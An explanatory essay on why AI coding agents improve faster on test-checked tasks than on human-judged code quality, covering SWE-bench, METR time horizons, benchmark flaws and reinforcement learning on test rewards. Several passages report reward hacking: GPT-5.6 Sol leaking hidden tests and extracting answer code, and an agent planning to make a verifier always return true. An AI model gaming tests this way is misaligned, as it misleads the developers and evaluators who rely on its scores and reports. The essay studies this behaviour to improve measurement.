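# The gap between verifiable and subjective capability gains in AI coding systems

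## What tests can check in code and what people must judge

AI coding systems use large language models to write and change software. A developer describes a bug or a wanted feature in ordinary English, and the system reads the existing code and edits it. Developers call such a system an agent when it does the whole job on its own. Researchers have mostly measured progress with tasks that another program can mark, because that kind of marking takes little effort and gives the same answer every time.

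Skill at tasks that tests can check is *verifiable ability*. Working programmers also care whether code is readable, whether its design will hold up under later changes and whether its documentation is useful. Someone has to read the code to judge these properties, which make up *judged quality*. A change may work perfectly and still be one that no experienced programmer would want in the project. The size of the gap between verifiable ability and judged quality in AI-written code, and whether it is growing, matters to anyone who uses test scores to forecast how AI will affect software work.

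### How a change gets into a project

A repository holds a software project's code, tests, documentation and the record of every past change. Many open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read, use and modify) keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site. Each repository there can have a list of issues, which are suggested improvements, tasks or questions. Anyone may open an issue on a public project. A pull request is a proposed change to the repository. The project's maintainers have the authority to accept or reject it, and accepting it means merging it into the main copy of the code. A pull request is *mergeable* when a maintainer could accept it without substantial further work.

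In an example from GitHub's documentation, a user notices that a blue banner on the Chinese version of the site makes the text in it unreadable. The user opens an issue that reports the problem and suggests a different background colour. People discuss the problem in the issue until they agree on a fix, and then a contributor opens a pull request with the change.

Code review takes place after a pull request is opened and before it is merged. Part of it is automatic, since many projects run their tests whenever someone submits a change. A test is a small program that calls a piece of the code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A person does the rest of the review by reading the code. The checklist in MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* includes whether the code is easy to understand, whether the names could be better, whether anything duplicates existing code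 and whether the design could improve. Reviewers often send a change back with comments, and the author revises it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that human developers mostly get to improve their work after feedback, while a model being evaluated gets one attempt.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

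Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this everyday process to build *SWE-bench*, a test for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix, and discarded the cases where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 lines.

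Each task has two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether a patch fixes the problem. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The grading then runs as follows.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the human fix. It does not receive the tests.
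2. It returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add.
3. The automatic grader restores a clean copy of the old codebase, installs it and adds the test files from the human pull request.
4. The grader applies the model's patch. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, the score is zero.
5. The grader runs the tests. The task counts as solved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure.

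A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The protocol described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives no partial credit, so a patch that fixes half of a bug scores the same as an invalid patch.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example. Sympy is a Python library for algebra, and one of its functions, kernS, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests (some of the original tests rejected correct solutions). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks with other programming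 languages, with images, and with longer and harder tasks.

### What falls outside the grade

A feature of a patch affects the score only if it changes the test results. To fix the kernS bug, one programmer might repair the faulty variable in a line or two. Another might leave the faulty lines alone, paste a second copy of the function underneath and send fractions to the copy. Both patches pass if they return the right expressions, but a maintainer would welcome the first and reject the second.

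Duplication of that kind is partly a problem of design, meaning how the parts of a program divide up the work and how easily someone can extend it later. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* that good design depends on knowing how a system is likely to grow. A test written for today's issue contains no information about that. Tests also don't check whether a patch makes unnecessary changes. A patch that fixes the bug and also rewrites three unrelated files gets full marks if the tests still pass, though a reviewer would have to read all of it and would probably ask for the extra edits to be removed.

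Tests can also miss violations of conventions that nobody writes down. Gu and colleagues describe an issue in astropy, a Python library for astronomy, that requested support for loading data from a new file format. Developers who add a format commonly write code for both reading and saving it, but the issue did not mention saving. The models that attempted the task wrote only the code for reading. Whether tests catch an omission like this depends on what the original developer happened to test.

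METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains that documentation is hard to test because it is free text, and it is hard to write a test for whether free text explains something well. The tests an agent writes don't affect its score either, because grading uses a separate set. Maintainers do value the agent's tests, because they can catch later edits that break the fix.

Even for correctness, the grade covers less than it may seem to. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the grader runs only the tests in files that the human pull request changed, so a patch could break another part of the project and still pass. They add that the task selection favours small, clearly described bugs, so few requests are vague or call for a new design.

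To record what a test run leaves out, METR used a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a submission. Its reviewers looked for five faults in each pull request:

- the core function is missing or wrong
- major parts of the change lack adequate tests
- key documentation is missing or below the project's standard
- the code breaks rules on formatting, style or data types
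- the code has some other quality problem, for instance being verbose, brittle or hard to maintain

Each item gets a 0 or a 1, and a pull request counts as mergeable only if it has none of the faults. The hidden tests provide evidence about the first item but almost none about the other four.

### Verifiable is a matter of degree

Properties of code vary in how fully software can check them, and correctness is not the only one it can check. Formatting is on METR's list of things that the hidden tests miss, but a linter, a program that scans code for breaches of style rules, can check most of it in seconds.

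| Property | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and style rules | Nearly every breach of a written rule | Whether the rule makes sense in this case |
| Behaviour | Outputs for the inputs in the tests | Cases for which nobody wrote a test |
| Speed | Running time on a chosen workload | Whether the gain justifies code that is harder to read |
| Security | Crashes on strange inputs, known dangerous patterns, proofs of chosen properties | Which threats matter, and which warnings are false alarms |
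| Documentation | Whether any text is there | Whether the text is accurate and helps |
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code | Whether merging them would make things clearer |
| Design | Rough proxies such as length and complexity | Whether the structure suits the project's future |

Good tools exist for checking the security of code. Gu and colleagues describe fuzzing, in which a program feeds unexpected inputs to the code and watches for failures, and static analysis, which looks for errors without running the code. They also describe formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code has some property, such as never reading memory it should not. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, someone must state a property before it can be proved, and static analysis raises false alarms. Gu and colleagues cite a report that users of one commercial tool,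 Coverity, stopped paying attention to its warnings when more than 30% were false. A benchmark could still include such checks, but the SWE-bench procedure does not. Insecure AI-written code is therefore some evidence that nobody checked its security, and weaker evidence that security can't be checked.

Design is different because it has no settled standard. Gu and colleagues mention the "rule of three", a habit among engineers of moving repeated code into a shared function only when it appears for the third time. A program can count the repetitions, but it is much harder for it to determine whether the three passages are alike by accident and will need to differ later. The right choice also varies between projects, because a team that needs very fast code may accept code that another team would consider unreadable.

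The boundary between what software can check and what people must judge can move. A convention becomes checkable once someone writes a linter rule for it. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, often against a rubric, may move the boundary further by turning opinions into scores that a computer can produce in bulk, though those scores may not match a maintainer's opinion. The boundary affects training as well as measurement, because developers now improve coding models partly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its output and gives no reward for anything the check leaves out.

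### Level gap and trend gap

People who say that AI is better at passing tests than at writing good code may be referring to either of two gaps. The *level gap* is the difference between the same models' test-based and judged scores at one time, ideally on the same tasks. If 40% of a model's patches pass the tests and reviewers would merge 10% of all its patches, the level gap is 30 percentage points. The *trend gap* is the difference between the rates at which the two scores improve.

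T is the test-based score, J is the judged score, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark two generations of models. The level gap for each generation is T − J. The trend gap per generation is (T₂ − T₁) − (J₂ − J₁), which equals the second level gap minus the first. The table gives two invented cases.

| | First generation | Second generation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant gap:** passes tests | 40% | 60% | 20 |
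| Reviewers would merge | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Level gap (points) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Widening gap:** passes tests | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Reviewers would merge | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Level gap (points) | 30 | 50 | 20 |

In the constant case, judged quality is behind but improving just as fast, so the gap is large and the trend gap is zero. In the widening case, the trend gap is 20 points per generation. The first-generation columns are identical, so a researcher who studied only those models could not tell which case applied, however carefully they measured.

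Percentages can also mislead about the gap. In the constant case, the merge rate triples while the pass rate rises by half, so comparing ratios would suggest that judged quality was catching up. Once a test score is near 100%, it has no room left to rise, so any improvement in the judged score narrows the gap in points, even if the models' verifiable ability is still improving quickly on tasks too hard for the benchmark to include.

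A *time horizon* avoids part of this problem. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Success can mean passing the tests or satisfying a reviewer, so one model can have two horizons. Suppose they are 60 minutes by tests and 10 minutes by review, and both double every four months. After four months they are 120 and 20 minutes. The difference in minutes has doubled, but the ratio is still six to one, and the judged horizon is still a little over ten months behind. METR thought in 2025 that performance on the softer goals might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. If the judged horizon instead doubled every eight months, the horizons after a year would be 480 minutes and about 28, and the ratio would have risen from six to about seventeen.

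## How fast test-scored coding ability has risen, and how far the scores can be trusted

When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released the Verified subset, and its GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those tasks. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

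These figures somewhat overstate the models' improvement. The Verified subset leaves out many tasks with unfair tests, so it is easier to do well on. Claude 2 also had to write its patch in one attempt, using files selected by a search program, whereas later models can open files, run commands and test their own edits. The software that gives a model these tools affects its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores jumped significantly after it upgraded this software in February 2026. Still, better tools seem unlikely to account for most of a rise from 2% to 80%.

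By then the top score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose even faster, with the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks going from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI reported this rise in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it also withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

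### Time horizons and how fast they double

METR's time horizons take longer to reach a ceiling than a pass rate does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

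p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. METR's March 2026 analysis gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon works out to about 70 minutes.

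A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can differ widely from one task to the next. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the figures in the table come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The o3 figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used an earlier, smaller set of tasks.

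| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR enlarged its task set in early 2026, and the newer figures suggest faster growth. A forum post on that update, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Its estimate for the period before 2024 is about threefold growth a year, or a doubling every seven or eight months.

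Epoch found a similar change in other data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: METR's horizon, Epoch's own general index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch warned that the three faster measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. WeirdML doesn't quite fit this pattern, because a program can check its answers too. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning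 models, so it could easily have missed a change.

METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, states in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This is evidence that subjective capabilities lagged behind verifiable ones in November 2026, but not that they were improving more slowly.

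### Projects larger than any benchmark task

Some very large programs also come with a ready-made check, and agents have begun to build them. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one example in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one in the programming language Rust. They produced about 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor.

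The agents ran large public test suites for compilers. For the kernel, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, so the agents knew where to look.

Carlini was less impressed by the things that no test had measured. He thought the Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. The programs it compiled also ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. (Speed is easy to measure, so that second fault probably says more about what Carlini asked for than about what software can check.)

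Agents also did most of the work of porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. Ports are unusually easy to check automatically because the new version should behave just as the old one did. The old version's test suite can be used to check the new one, and nobody has to decide what the program should do. Most new software has no such reference. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated that horizons on easily checked tasks like these are far longer than METR's published ones. The compiler and the port are therefore good evidence of what agents can now do when their work can be checked automatically, but poor evidence of how they would do on projects where much of the work is figuring out the requirements.

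### Tests that are too strict

A test can make a model's score too low by failing a patch that works, or too high by passing one that doesn't.

OpenAI looked mainly for the first kind of error in SWE-bench Verified. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the issue never mentioned. For example, one set of tests for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imported a function named "get_annotation". The issue had not asked for a function with that name, so a correct patch without one would crash the tests.

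Another 18.8% of the audited tasks tested behaviour that the issue did not request. For example, one Sympy pull request had fixed three separate problems in one function. The benchmark described only one of the problems to models but tested for all three fixes. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model found them hard, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. Broken tasks are bound to be common among hard ones. The broken tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch had previously estimated. If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%, and the best model was at 80.9%. The slow progress of late 2025 was probably due in large part to the benchmark.

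Some models passed tasks that they should not have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a task from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to see what they remembered, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. This problem, known as contamination, pushes scores up, while overly strict tests push them down. The two errors don't neatly cancel, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass strict tests that reject other good code.

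### Tests that are too weak

Weak tests, which let incorrect code pass, matter more for the comparison with human reviewers. OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find them because it covered tasks that o3 often failed.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro was broader. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task and a researcher make the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken lies between the two results.

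Most of the faults would make correct solutions fail, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. Weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) according to the agents' review and 9.4% (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers. The engineers' figure may well be the better one, since OpenAI regarded the agents' review as conservative. Both figures could be too low if the first filter missed weak tests, which are easy to miss when everything passes.

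A more direct method is to run more tests on patches that have already passed. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu did this for three AI tools in their 2025 paper *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They found that 7.8% of patches had counted as correct but failed the developers' full test suites, parts of which SWE-bench skips. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and inspected a sample of the differences by hand. Altogether, they estimated that weak checking had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. In *UTBoost*, also from 2025, Boxi Yu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests and found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

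Both recounts cover older systems with much lower scores than today's. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, or subtler ones that the extra tests would also miss. Six points is a reasonable guess at the size of the problem in that period, but it shouldn't be used to correct a 2026 score.

### How firm the time horizons are

METR's time horizons have different weaknesses. The test set has only about 230 tasks, which range in length from one second to over 20 hours, with none above 30. The best models now solve many of the longest tasks, so few remain that could show the limits of their ability. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

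Small choices in the analysis matter at that end of the scale. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, are left out. The drop could indicate contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR thinks it is more likely that the model is very good at a few public tasks that involve optimizing code.

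A model's 50% horizon can fall when it passes more tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the figure fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could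 change the trend.

Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could distort comparisons between test-based and judged horizons. A judged horizon of a few minutes could double quickly because difficulty barely rises in that range, and so seem to be catching up with a test-based horizon that had already passed 30 minutes.

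All these tasks are also tidier than most work. METR makes them self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and compares the models with people who are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, uses data on internal work at OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter and, at OpenAI, have grown more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart.

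### What happens when the model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three published time horizons, and the choice between them depends on how one treats cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without doing what the grader was meant to measure. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same basic setup.

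| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks, and the model cheated on several of them. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the model seems to fail so rarely on long tasks that the fitted success rate doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the set. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks and puts the upper end of the horizon's interval at more than five years of full-time work.

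METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems sensible for judging whether the model did the job. It may be too harsh as a measure of ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, which makes the 270-hour figure very hard to believe.

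SWE-bench has a similar weakness. A repository normally contains its history, including later changes, so a model could look up the human fix there. Epoch deletes that part of the history and blocks internet access before it runs the benchmark. A pass rate from a less careful setup may include copied answers.

### Wrong behaviour inside the measured gap

The level gap (T − J, the pass rate minus the merge rate) includes patches rejected because they don't work, as well as those rejected for poor style, weak design or missing documentation. METR's maintainers found functional faults in some of the patches that had passed the tests.

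W is the share of all patches that pass the tests but behave wrongly, whether because the tests are weak or because the model cheated. S is the share that behave correctly but fail because the tests are too strict. The share that work is T − W + S, and the part of the gap that concerns judged quality is T − W + S − J. Suppose T is 60%, J is 30%, W is 6% and S is 4%. The measured gap is 30 points, and six of those points are bugs. The strict tests also reject four points of working code, so the gap in judged quality is 30 − 6 + 4 = 28 points.

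These errors can also create a trend gap. If W rises from 2% to 8% between two generations, and the shares of patches that really work and that reviewers would merge stay the same, T and the measured gap both rise by six points. Yet the newer model would be no more capable than the older one, and its code would be no worse in design or documentation. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating, this could be happening with current models. A study that finds a widening gap therefore needs to report how many of the rejected patches didn't work.

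## Why training may improve checkable skills faster

During pretraining, a coding model learns to predict text and code from a huge collection of existing writing. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), reinforcement learning on test results has become a standard way to improve coding models. METR suggested in 2025 that the popularity of this method might make AI systems better at work that a program can grade than at other work.

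### How a passed test becomes a reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) describes it in detail. With test results as the reward, GRPO works as follows.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. These attempts form a group.
2. A grader runs the tests on each attempt. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.
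3. The training program works out each attempt's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Limits on the size of each adjustment keep the model from changing too abruptly.
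5. The process repeats with other tasks.

The formula for the advantage is

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the kernS bug in Sympy. Two attempts repair the faulty variable cleanly, one pastes in a second copy of the whole function, and one doesn't work. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

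| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1 | +0.58 |
| Clean fix | 1 | +0.58 |
| Pasted copy that works | 1 | +0.58 |
| Failure | 0 | −1.73 |

An attempt that fixes the bug but also pastes in a needless copy of code gets the same advantage as the clean fixes. Because the advantage applies to every token in an attempt, training makes the needless copy more likely along with the lines that fix the bug.

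Rewarding only passing tests doesn't by itself make a model's code worse. If clean and sloppy attempts pass equally often, training encourages both equally, and the mix stays about the same. Code would get worse if some bad habit made attempts more likely to pass. For instance, wrapping code in error handlers can keep a program from crashing during a test while hiding faults from whoever maintains it. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, October 2025), a post from the coding-agent company Cognition, blames test-only rewards for "AI slop", meaning verbose code with too many such handlers. The claim comes from people who build these systems, but they were also announcing a model trained differently, and they published no measurements to support the claim.

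In the extreme case, an attempt cheats by tampering with the tests. It still gets a reward of 1 if the grader doesn't detect it, so training makes tampering more likely. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites a training run at a leading developer in which an agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". Reward hacking learned this way could inflate the measured gap.

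The formula also gives the model nothing to learn from when all four attempts fail or all four pass, because their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. A model therefore stops learning from a task once it always passes, however ugly its solutions are. If it always fails a task, developers can instead reward the share of tests passed, but *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* reports that this doesn't reliably produce better models, partly because partially correct attempts can lead to conflicting updates to the model. The all-or-nothing reward can still work well. Together AI, a cloud computing company, used one to raise an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps.

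### Checking while the agent works

Ryan Greenblatt argued in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that easy checks help AI systems both during training and while working. Developers can train on the checks and use them to compare training methods. An agent can write a test suite, run it, fix whatever fails and repeat. It may still make foolish decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can keep trying. Without such checks, it often doesn't recognise its own mistakes.

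He divides tasks into three kinds (the examples here are not his):

1. Tasks that the agent can check easily and cheaply by itself, such as porting a program that has a thorough test suite.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation but the agent can't easily check itself, such as a SWE-bench issue with hidden tests.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check, such as designing a program that will suit next year's features.

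Greenblatt thinks the performance gap is much larger between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If so, the agent's own checking probably matters more than training, since developers can train on both of the first two kinds. The level gap on SWE-bench, where hidden tests and reviewers grade the same patches, has more to do with the smaller difference, between the second and third kinds. Comparing Carlini's compiler with a typical reviewed pull request would combine both differences and exaggerate the effect of RLVR.

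Greenblatt attributes poor code quality to weak "taste", the ability to make good decisions when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks AI systems' taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. One possible reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and doesn't carry over well to other domains. He estimates that pretraining is progressing perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

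This part of the argument predicts a trend gap, and its evidence is mostly his own experience. He had agents attempt two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, but the code quality was low, and he had to remind them to tidy up even though he had already instructed them to. He later developed approaches that he thinks would have made the quality mostly acceptable. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining is the bottleneck, because he changed only how he used the models.

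### Other explanations for the same pattern

A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that agents do well on these huge projects mainly because the projects are easy to split up. Someone porting a program can pick one failing test, check what the old version does, write the missing piece and run the other tests to make sure nothing else broke. A person with a few days and little knowledge of the whole program could make steady progress this way, so a very large team of such people could finish the project. The commenter would expect that team to make many mistakes wherever there were no tests and to write code that was hard to maintain. Agents' ports have roughly the same faults. If the commenter is right, the agents' real time horizon might be a few days or a week, and their messy code would come partly from the way the work was divided.

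Greenblatt broadly agreed, but noted that he had assumed a budget no larger than the cost of human labour, which rules out an unlimited team. The objection is a good one for projects like the compiler, but it explains much less of the gap on SWE-bench, where most fixes are short and there is little work to divide.

Skills may also transfer. A model that gets better at working out how a program works in order to pass tests may also get better at organising one. Kadam compared 13 current models on programming contests held after 1 July 2026 and on separate measures of code quality. Models that solved more contest problems had far fewer maintainability faults per thousand lines, as counted by an automatic analyser (a correlation of −0.96), and got higher readability and maintainability scores from an LLM judge (0.90). Their code was hardly any more efficient (0.22 on the study's main measure).

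Software can measure efficiency much more easily than readability, so if checkability alone drove progress, one would expect the opposite result. The likely explanation is that a check affects training only if it is part of the reward, and a slow program still passes ordinary tests if it finishes in time. The strong correlation for maintainability is some evidence of transfer. But the developers of the strongest models also do more pretraining and may reward quality directly, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a trend gap, because two scores can rise together across models while one rises twice as fast.

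### Training with a reward for quality

If the gap exists because training doesn't reward quality, developers could add a reward for it. In 2025, METR considered it an important question whether LLM judges could provide useful rewards for subjective work, because if they could, the gap would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

Robeyns and Aitchison scored code quality with an automatic analyser instead of a judge. The analyser checks for problems such as needless complexity, unused code, missing documentation and common security flaws. It weights each problem from 0.5 (trivial) to 10 (critical) and calculates a quality score of 1/(1 + W), where W is the total weight. The full reward is 20% for correct formatting, 30% for the share of tests passed and 50% for quality.

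These weights have an odd consequence in the kernS example. Suppose the analyser finds two minor problems in the pasted copy, with a total weight of 1.5, and so gives it a quality score of 0.4. Suppose also the failed attempt passes no tests but has no problems the analyser can detect. The table compares the weighted sum with a stricter rule that gives zero to any attempt that fails the tests.

| Attempt | Reward, weighted sum | Advantage | Reward, failures get zero | Advantage |
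|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1.0 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.80 |
| Clean fix | 1.0 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.80 |
| Pasted copy that works | 0.7 | −1.00 | 0.7 | +0.06 |
| Tidy failure | 0.7 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.65 |

Both rules favour the clean fixes, but the weighted sum discourages working code with two small blemishes exactly as much as code that doesn't work.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small open models on 200 synthetic Python problems, with and without the quality part of the reward, and tested them on other problems.

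| Model | Quality score without → with | Tests passed without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

To test whether Qwen had only learned to score well on the analyser, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions without revealing which model wrote which. People preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that a reward can improve quality as people judge it, at least for a small model on short problems. OLMo passed fewer tests, although the paper concludes that correctness did not suffer. The reward weights may have caused this, since a weak model can improve its quality score more easily than it can solve the problem.

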